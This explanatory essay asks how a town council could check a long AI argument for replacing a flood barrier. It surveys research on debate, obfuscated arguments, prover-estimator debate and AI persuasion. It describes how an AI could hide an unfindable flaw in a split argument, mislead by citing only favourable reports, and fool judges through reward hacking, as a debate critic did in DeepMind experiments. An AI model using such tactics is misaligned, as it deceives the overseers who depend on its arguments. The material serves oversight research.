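Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people examine GPT-5's answers to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, presented in six formats. They planted a single error in some of the answers. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged more correct answers as wrong, and they showed high trust but little willingness to check. Participants saw whole answers, so the study didn't test one-step checking, but its results are a reason not to choose a format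 just because the councillors find it clear.

Splitting has had mixed results when language models do the checking. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but made checking about two to four times as expensive. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that tended to accept multipart statements when the evidence supported only part of them.

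One explanation for the mixed results is that checkers often get the wrong evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated claims from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting improved a language model's verdicts when each subclaim came with its own evidence and a reliable label. When the researchers repeated all the evidence beside every subclaim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. Wrong labels on subclaims also led to wrong verdicts on whole claims, but abstaining on a subclaim did less damage than making a confident mistake.

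For the flood barrier, the person checking step 21 should therefore receive the river readings and the details of the curve rather than the whole engineering report. The form should also allow "I can't tell" as an answer.

Splitting an argument into steps may help weak checkers most. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI systems resolve their disagreements step by step. With the weakest model as judge, the stepwise method did 6.3 per cent better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. These comparisons used only one pair of AI systems. Still, councillors without technical training are closer to the weak judge's position.

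### Forty likely steps can make an unlikely conclusion

Suppose that each of the 40 steps is 98 per cent likely to be true, that the steps are independent, and that the recommendation is right only if all of them are true. Almost any threshold would pass every step. The probability that the recommendation is right is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45.

The council would then have an argument whose steps all passed but whose conclusion was probably wrong. Ought's test would not detect this because it depends only on the weakest step, not on how many steps there are. For the conclusion to be 95 per cent likely, each of the 40 steps would have to be about 99.87 per cent likely.

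The result depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If twenty steps rely on the same river gauge, they may well all be right or all be wrong, and the overall probability could be higher. Without any assumption about independence, a 98 per cent probability for each step implies only that the conclusion's probability is between 20 and 98 per cent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in assessing whether an AI system is safe, where correlated uncertainty makes it hard to combine separate judgements into an overall one.

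The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary. A single chain of 20 steps, each 98 per cent likely, has a 67 per cent chance of holding. With two independent chains of ten steps, either of which is enough to support the conclusion, the chance that at least one holds is 97 per cent. An AI system can therefore strengthen a long argument by giving the council a second, separate reason to replace the barrier.

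Mistaken rejections accumulate in the same way. If checkers wrongly reject 2 per cent of sound steps, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument of 40 steps has a 55 per cent chance of having at least one step rejected. In Ought's depth-2 test, 14 of the 24 true claims failed, even though each had only about four steps.

A checkability rule should therefore require a probability for each step and for the whole recommendation, and a statement of which steps depend on the same evidence. The checkers should supply these numbers, because a developer could write 99.9 per cent beside everything. Even then, few people can tell a 98 per cent step from a 99.9 per cent step by judgement alone, and over 40 independent steps that difference changes the chance that every step is right from 45 to 96 per cent.

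A limit on length is easier to enforce. If each step independently has a 98 per cent probability of being correct, an argument can have up to five steps and keep its overall probability above 90 per cent, or up to eleven and keep it above 80. However, a limit gives the author a reason to pack several claims into one step, and complicated steps misled many of Ought's judges. The rule would have to let checkers send back any step that contains more than one claim or inference.

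The drafter could also set standards for the checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a person accepts a language model's answer based only on the checks it passes. The protocol's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Before the council relied on its checkers, the clerk could mix steps with known faults into their work and count how many they caught. This would roughly measure both kinds of error together.

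### How people judge premises and inferences

People asked to assess an argument tend to examine its premises and neglect the link from premises to claim. Shaw (1996) found that people's counterarguments mostly disputed whether the premises were true, rather than how well they supported the claim. Participants in Neuman, Glassner and Weinstock (2004) were explicitly told to evaluate the link, but judged plausibility instead. People do better when they have to rate separately how believable the premises are and how strong the argument is.

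A checking form should therefore ask, for each inference, whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. A councillor might agree that the yearly chance of a flood is 1 per cent and that the years are independent, and then accept a ten-year chance of 30 per cent without noticing that it doesn't follow.

Prior beliefs are a harder problem. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people how strongly they believed various political claims and how good they found arguments for or against them. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but the largest effect of belief on their ratings was greater than the largest effect of argument quality. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that the effect of belief was roughly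 three times as large in the first of the three experiments.

The researchers used essentially the same sentences to write deliberately inconsistent arguments for opposing political positions, changing only the order and the conclusion. Hedrih reports that left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. This is difficult to excuse as the reasonable influence of belief, where a person who has good grounds for a conclusion expects arguments for it to be sound.

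People may also fail to notice inconsistency. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated arguments on eight political topics. In some arguments, a statement that went against the conclusion sat between two that supported it. Participants rated these below good arguments but above arguments that relied on a well-known figure's endorsement. Such contradictions would be even harder to find if each checker saw only one step. If step 8 assumed that patching would keep the barrier sound for ten years and step 30 assumed that it wouldn't, two checkers could each approve their own step.

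*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), a British study with 840 participants, likewise found that people rated identical arguments about immigration according to their existing attitudes. All these experiments concern divisive political subjects, and few people have strong feelings about technical questions such as the thickness of a steel gate. The effect is more likely to matter in steps 37 to 40, where the AI system weighs safety against taxes. For the technical steps, hiding the recommendation from the checkers should help.

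Using a language model as the judge wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found that models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-made argument against it, even when instructed to judge only the rhetoric.

### Whether hard problems split cleanly

All this assumes that someone can divide the argument without losing anything important. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this is often impossible. His attack on problem factorization, as researchers call this kind of division, was deliberately one-sided, and he said it expressed his intuitions more than his considered view.

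Wentworth's examples come mainly from ordinary work. In one, a business owner who doesn't know the law writes a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. He expects them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He also cites another experiment by Ought, in which people took turns working on a mathematical programming problem in a shared document, with a few minutes each. According to a participant he spoke to, people spent most of their time catching up and repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

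He objects to using decomposition as a general method for supervising AI, because such a method has to work on nearly every problem, and a single part that people can't divide may ruin the result. He accepts that production lines split manufacturing well, and he is more optimistic about mathematics.

Other researchers replied that companies achieve things no individual could, often by dividing the work. Wentworth answered that a group's success doesn't by itself show that decomposition works, because decomposition requires that no one person do a large share of the thinking. Another reply was that copies of an AI system could avoid some of the problems of human organisations. They might share a goal and have no office politics, and designers could work out an elaborate procedure once for all of them, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed that avoiding repeated training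 could be a real advantage and wanted people to test it. He was less impressed by shared goals, because he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still struggled to coordinate.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* takes the more moderate view that splitting an argument still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even though some parts will require judgement and experts will disagree about them.

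This condition is easier to meet under a checkability rule than in Wentworth's examples, where people have to solve a problem together. The AI system has already built the argument, so the council's checkers only have to find out whether it holds. But they can still miss connections between steps. Suppose an accountant checking step 30 sees a yearly levy for a new reservoir upstream, confirms the amount and moves on. The hydrologist never sees step 30. He would have realised that the reservoir lowers flood peaks, which undermines the forecast in step 21.

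The council could reduce this risk by having at least one competent person read all 40 steps together, looking for contradictions and for facts in one branch that matter in another. If the argument is too long or technical for any one person to follow, the council can't do this, and approval of every step is much weaker evidence that the recommendation is right.

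## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

An opponent who disputes an AI system's argument usually has to find a false step in it. Sometimes the opponent cannot, even when it is as capable as the system and knows that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with people as the debaters and the judges, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into steps so that it contains a flaw nobody can find with reasonable effort.

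### How the problem arose

The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. Barnes and Christiano used online workers as judges. They selected people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions in a screening test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

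One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They repeatedly split their answers into subclaims and picked one to argue about, until they reached a statement the judge could assess. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop the dishonest debater from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of words. Even then, that debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, because in the early rounds nobody could tell which subclaim contained the mistake. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

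The author of such an argument doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose that an AI system wants to convince the town council that a patched flood barrier will fail within ten years, and that this is false. The system picks a related claim that nobody can easily settle and that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and then asserts two steps:

- Salt water has reached the foundations.
- If salt water has reached the foundations, a patched barrier will fail within ten years.

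Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of these steps is false. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if salt water has reached the foundations, the second step is false, and otherwise the first one is. The system can then defend each step with two more steps of the same kind. After five rounds, the argument rests on 32 steps. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

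Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a computer can quickly show isn't prime, although finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can choose a number X and assert that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which.

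They don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than checking the proof that it isn't prime. Such an explanation was harder to give in the physics debates. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is going to get messy, but can't easily justify that feeling to a layperson.

### Why surviving questions isn't enough

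Suppose a checkability rule accepts any argument that survives questioning. An honest opponent of the 32-step argument can say only that one step is false and that each has about a 3 per cent chance of being the false one. The council examines a few steps, finds nothing wrong and accepts the argument.

The council could instead reject an argument whenever an opponent says this, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each contained about 30 claims, even though less than half of each argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

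Spot checks do little to tell the two cases apart, since checking one random step would miss the flaw 31 times out of 32. The council could check all 32 steps, but the author can keep splitting them, and 20 rounds of splitting would produce more than a million steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument. Two later forms of debate try to use these conditions. Doubly-efficient debate relies on an argument short enough to write out in full, and prover-estimator debate relies on a robust one.

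### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prevent obfuscation by requiring the first AI system to write out its entire argument in steps that a person can judge. A second system then points to a step it considers false, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

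The author has written out every step in full, so the honest opponent can find the flaw by predicting how a person would judge each one.

People may disagree about a step, so the first system can give a probability instead of a verdict. In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first system leaves out a study and estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second system objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if close to three quarters of them find such a flaw.

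In this version, the number of judgements depends on K, which limits how far the conclusion's probability can move when human judgements shift slightly. If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point in the judgements moves the conclusion's probability by at most one point. The number of samples grows with the square of K, and K can be about as large as the number of steps in a chain where every step matters. Even when K is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples with the constants in the published protocol, presumably because the researchers chose those constants to make the proof work rather than for practical use.

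The greater difficulty is writing the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. A reader suggested that both sides write out their arguments in advance, and Barnes and Christiano replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

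If the AI system can write out the full support for each of its 40 steps, the council should require it to do so. A residents' group could then use its own AI system to look for a false step, and a hydrologist would have to judge only the step it named. But the full support for the flood curve in step 21 might have to cover thousands of corrections to old river records, as well as the choice of curve.

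### One round of prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let the AI system leave most of its argument unwritten. In their example, one system proposes a change to a large program and a second system reviews the code. In an ordinary debate, the reviewer might claim that one function returns the wrong value, and then that a library function doesn't behave as the first system says. Eventually the dispute narrows to which version of the library the program uses, which a person can look up. Doubly-efficient debate would instead require the first system to document how and why every piece of the code works.

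Reviewers often can't find a bug, but they can tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely. Prover-estimator debate uses this. The prover splits the claim that the code works into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low.

A round works as follows, with invented tests and numbers:

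1. The prover has claimed that the code works, and the estimator has given this a probability of 0.6.
2. The prover says that 0.6 is too low. It could also say "too high" or "about right".
3. The prover offers three subclaims, each saying that the code passes a different set of tests. The code counts as working if at least two of them are true.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Suppose it treats the subclaims as independent and gives each one 0.9.
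5. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities. At least two subclaims are true in about 97 per cent of draws.
6. The prover scores the result of the draw, 1 or 0, minus 0.6. On average it gains 0.37, before any weighting for the round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover had said "too high", it would have lost this amount.
7. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the next round is about that subclaim.

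In the last round, a person judges the claim and this verdict replaces the random draw. In notation, the reward in round k is

r^k × s × (result − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability and s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The rounds count down to zero and r is normally less than 1, so later rounds are worth more.

The estimator could have avoided its average loss of 0.37 by giving each subclaim a probability of about 0.57, which is consistent with 0.6. But if the code does pass the tests, the prover can pick one test and say that 0.57 is too low. When a person confirms the result, the prover gains 0.43. Later rounds carry more weight, so an estimator that underrates a well-supported claim will lose more than it gained earlier.

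Suppose the code doesn't work, and the prover obfuscates by offering q subclaims, exactly one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The estimator can say that one of them is certainly false and that each has a 1/q chance of being the false one. Every random draw will then contain a false subclaim, which agrees with the estimator's view that the code doesn't work. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim next, but the estimator's probability for it was off by only 1/q. If the prover obfuscates again, the error falls to at most 1/q². The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, even though nobody has found the bug.

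### Completeness, soundness and stability

The main theorem concerns the prover's average reward. It uses a number ρ (the Greek letter rho), which limits how sensitive a conclusion may be to errors in its subclaims. For an argument with d levels of splitting, the theorem makes two promises:

- Completeness: if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it raises, and each split meets the limit ρ, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
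- Soundness: for any prover there is an estimator, needing comparable computing power, that holds the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions on which the prover's answer is right.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover can get an expected reward of at least 1/256, while one that answers half the questions wrong can be limited to about 1/512. Training on these rewards should favour the honest prover.

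A split that meets the limit is called ρ-stable. Take the correct answers to the subclaims and introduce errors at random, so that each answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. Then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold for every pattern of errors, including those in which several subclaims are wrong together. The condition limits each subclaim's marginal probability of error, which is its chance of being wrong averaged over all outcomes for the others. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities instead, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected definition and theorem.

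Only completeness requires stability. If the prover has only an unstable argument, it may fail to win with a true claim, but false claims don't become easier to defend.

### A chain and a majority

Suppose two arguments each depend on 40 independent subclaims. In the first, all 40 must be true, and in the second, any 21 are enough.

| | All 40 must be true | Any 21 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the conclusion if each subclaim has a probability of 0.99 | 0.67 | over 0.999 |
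| Probability of the conclusion if each subclaim has a probability of 0.97 | 0.30 | over 0.999 |
| Smallest possible ρ when all 40 are in fact true | 40 | 2 |

Lowering each subclaim's probability from 0.99 to 0.97 makes the chain's conclusion improbable but hardly affects the majority. If each subclaim has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chain's conclusion can be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time, because a different subclaim can fail each time. Overturning the majority requires 20 subclaims to fail at once, which can happen at most 2 per cent of the time at the same error rate.

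Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, the claim holds even if up to a sixth of all the studies have critical flaws. In this example, ρ is 4. They expect ρ to be similarly small wherever people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments.

The prover can fail to defend the chain even if every subclaim is true. The estimator can assign each of the 40 subclaims a 1 in 40 chance of being the only false one, as it should for an obfuscated argument. The prover can detect that this is wrong, but it can show an error of only 1/40 on whichever subclaim it picks. Setting ρ to 40 would restore the guarantee in principle, but the guaranteed reward would fall to 1/1,600 even with a single level of splitting.

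Barnes and Christiano's original problem was to distinguish sound arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate leaves this problem unsolved because it makes both kinds lose, unless the honest prover can find a better-supported argument for the same conclusion.

### What a stability test would do to the rule

A checkability rule could use this idea and accept an argument only if small errors in its steps would not change its conclusion. The council's clerk could collect the checkers' probabilities, lower them all by two percentage points and see whether the recommendation still holds.

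Such a rule would reject some correct arguments, and it wouldn't treat the council's two options alike. Suppose that patching is safe only if all 40 old welds in the barrier are sound, and they are. The argument for patching is a chain, with ρ = 40. If instead one weld has cracked, someone arguing against patching only has to identify that weld, so ρ = 1. The rule would therefore make it harder to prove the barrier safe than to prove it dangerous. The council may well want that bias, but the drafter should choose it deliberately.

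The AI system may be able to find a sturdier argument, because it needs only one stable split, however many unstable ones exist. Instead of relying on 40 separate weld inspections, it could cite a load test of the whole barrier, an ultrasound survey and the barrier's performance in past floods, if any two of these would be enough to support its conclusion.

This won't work for mathematical proofs, because a single bad line can make a proof fail and more evidence is no substitute for a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might have to give mathematical subclaims as proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For the flood barrier, a program could check the arithmetic on costs, but the condition of the steel would need several kinds of evidence.

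### A guarantee about training

The theorem is about average results across many questions, and it is useful for training AI systems. The score in any one debate is only an imperfect sign of who is right, so a council that saw the prover win a single debate about its barrier would have no guarantee that the prover was right.

The result for trained systems also assumes that they reach an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it almost optimally. At that equilibrium, a prover that can answer its own subclaims and split them stably will be right on nearly all questions. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every stage, which nobody could run in practice.

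The size of that estimator grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10^36 for 40, so the AI system would have to split its 40-step argument into only a few subclaims per round. The theorem also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to deal with systematic human errors and with provers that hide information in their subclaims.

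For these reasons, the protocol would be more useful to a regulator that licenses AI systems than to a council. According to the paper, a developer can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded, and a regulator could ask for that figure. The figure would be only part of the evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan from the UK's AI Security Institute for arguing that a powerful AI system is safe, also calls for good human input and for guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour.

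### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their study, *When Debate Fails*, as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, as prover and estimator. Larger models stood in for the human judge.

The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Its prover hardly changed its behaviour and mostly earned negative rewards. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5.

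Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, but say the results don't refute the theory. They also list small models, shallow splits and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. In the theoretical game the estimator learns to minimise the prover's reward, but in the study it learned to match the judge's answers. The study never measured obfuscation, since the systems failed to learn even without a deliberately hidden flaw. The results show that the protocol is hard to train at this scale, but provide almost no evidence on whether it stops obfuscated arguments.

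Ordinary debate has done better in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, with a weaker language model as the judge. When the judge's verdict on a solution was the only reward, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. Adding a critic that attacked each solution raised the peak accuracy and closed about 45 per cent of the gap to a solver trained on the correct answers. The accompanying paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adds that solvers learned to fool a weaker judge faster, but another round of debate could compensate.

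*debate with self play best of n optimization* also found that extra rounds made judges harder to fool. But optimising both sides worked about as well as optimising the solver against a fixed critic, so those tasks provided no evidence that an opponent needs to adapt, as the estimator does in the theorem. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

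The critic in the DeepMind experiments also learned to fool the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early trials, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible output. A council that let opponents defeat an argument just by insisting that it must contain a flaw would invite the same tactic. But limiting length may also keep a critic from explaining a real but subtle flaw, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge.

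## True statements that mislead when put together

An AI system can mislead a town council without stating a falsehood or drawing an invalid inference. It only has to leave things out.

Suppose that engineers have written 20 independent reports on the flood barrier, eight in favour of replacing it now and twelve against. Each report is modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that an engineer is twice as likely to reach a given conclusion if it is right as if it is wrong. The councillors start at even odds. The AI system quotes the eight favourable reports accurately and doesn't mention the others.

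If the councillors take these eight reports as the full record, they should double their odds eight times:

2^8 = 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent.

Each of the twelve missing reports would halve the odds again, so the full record gives

2^8 / 2^12 = 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent.

The selective argument passes every local check. A checker who receives the fourth report can confirm that the engineer measured the corrosion properly and recommended replacement. No checker receives any of the twelve opposing reports, because the system never cited them. The argument would also pass a stability test, since the odds would still be 64 to 1 for replacement if two of the eight reports were worthless. A system working for the other side could cite only the twelve opposing reports and bring the council to odds of 4,096 to 1 against replacement.

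Both arguments assume, without saying so, that the cited reports are the whole record or a fair sample of it. A checkability rule could require the system to state this assumption as a separate step, such as "These are all the reports on the barrier in the town's archive." The clerk could then look in the archive and find that the statement is false. This works when the record is finite and someone else holds a copy. It works less well for evidence that nobody can list completely, such as studies of similar barriers around the world. For that evidence, the system could at most state where it searched and what it excluded.

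Even knowing the number of reports would help the councillors. If they knew that there were 20 and that the system would have cited every favourable one, they could work out that the other 12 were neutral or opposed. The right probability would then lie somewhere between 6 and 99.6 per cent, a range wide enough to justify asking for the other reports.

True statements can also mislead by repeating the same evidence. If all eight engineers had relied on the same corrosion survey, their reports together might be little stronger as evidence than one report, and the odds would be closer to 2 to 1. A long argument already needs to state which evidence its claims share, and that statement would reveal the repetition.

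### Why facts matter so much

In experiments, AI systems persuade people most effectively by supplying a lot of information. Selective evidence therefore matters more than it would if they persuaded mainly by flattery or fear, which a checkability rule could exclude.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The study covered 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

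The models followed either one of eight persuasion strategies or a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

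The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. This is a correlation, so something else that varied with the number of claims may have caused part of the effect.

A language model with web search rated 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them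 inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent.

The false claims may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than a cause of it. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If this holds generally, a rule that removed every false claim would improve accuracy but do little to weaken one-sided persuasion. About 16 of the 22.5 claims would remain, all true and chosen to support the same conclusion. A checkability rule might even push developers towards using many facts, the most effective technique, because it would restrict emotional appeals but not the number of checkable facts.

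### How AI systems compare with expert persuaders

The experiments with expert persuaders also suggest that the volume of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the retitled version of their June preprint, reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems and human persuaders argued by text message, and the people they tried to persuade weren't told which they were talking to. The table gives the results for political attitudes in points on a 100-point scale.

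| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves. They had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then received coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

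The AI systems ordinarily wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited their messages to about 55 words and slowed their replies to about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised their average donation by 14.7 pence more than professional canvassers did.

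### Elections and quizzes

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested AI persuasion around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model supported rose by about two to three points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The effect reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

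Supplying facts was again one of the strongest predictors of success. The researchers had told the models to stick to facts, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. A council that let two AI systems argue against each other couldn't assume they were equally accurate just because they had the same instructions.

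Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. A quiz can show this because its questions have correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

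People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. This rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. People therefore chose the answer Claude supported 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which made them about 1.8 times as likely to choose it when it was right. People who worked alone were about 2.4 times as likely to choose an answer when it was right as when it was wrong. A person's final choice was therefore slightly weaker evidence of the truth after a conversation with a persuader that argued for both right and wrong answers. Claude was free to use false statements as well as selected true ones to mislead people, so the quiz doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

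### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

Tom Stafford, who writes a newsletter about reasoning, argues in *Language models are persuasive* (2025) that if facts and arguments work better than psychological tricks, then people respond to reasons, and AI systems have no secret way around their judgement. He adds that people have been able to fill books with lies for centuries. He expects people to lose trust in models that prove unreliable, and says that anyone who hears one side from an AI system will probably hear the other side elsewhere.

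The quiz results give his view some support. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Liu and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice later.

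Hackenburg and colleagues are more worried, because the people in their experiments seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers accept that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, but warn that a rapid stream of claims might overwhelm them. If people can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the systems.

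Stafford seems right that these systems persuade by ordinary means, but his optimism depends on people finding out when a system has misled them. Quiz takers could sometimes tell because they already knew the answer. The councillors may wait decades to learn whether they should have replaced the barrier, and if the system told them nothing false, checking its statements won't reveal that it misled them. They would have to hear the other side to find out, and a rule can help ensure that they do.

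### Doubts about effects outside experiments

People may not sit through such conversations in ordinary life. The researchers paid their participants, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) write in the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that it is unclear whether people would choose to keep up demanding political discussions with an AI system. Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns contain many competing messages, which people can ignore. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted in its summary.

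Changed opinions may not lead to changed behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But in experiments with 14,779 people, it found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations with AI systems and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation to Save the Children.

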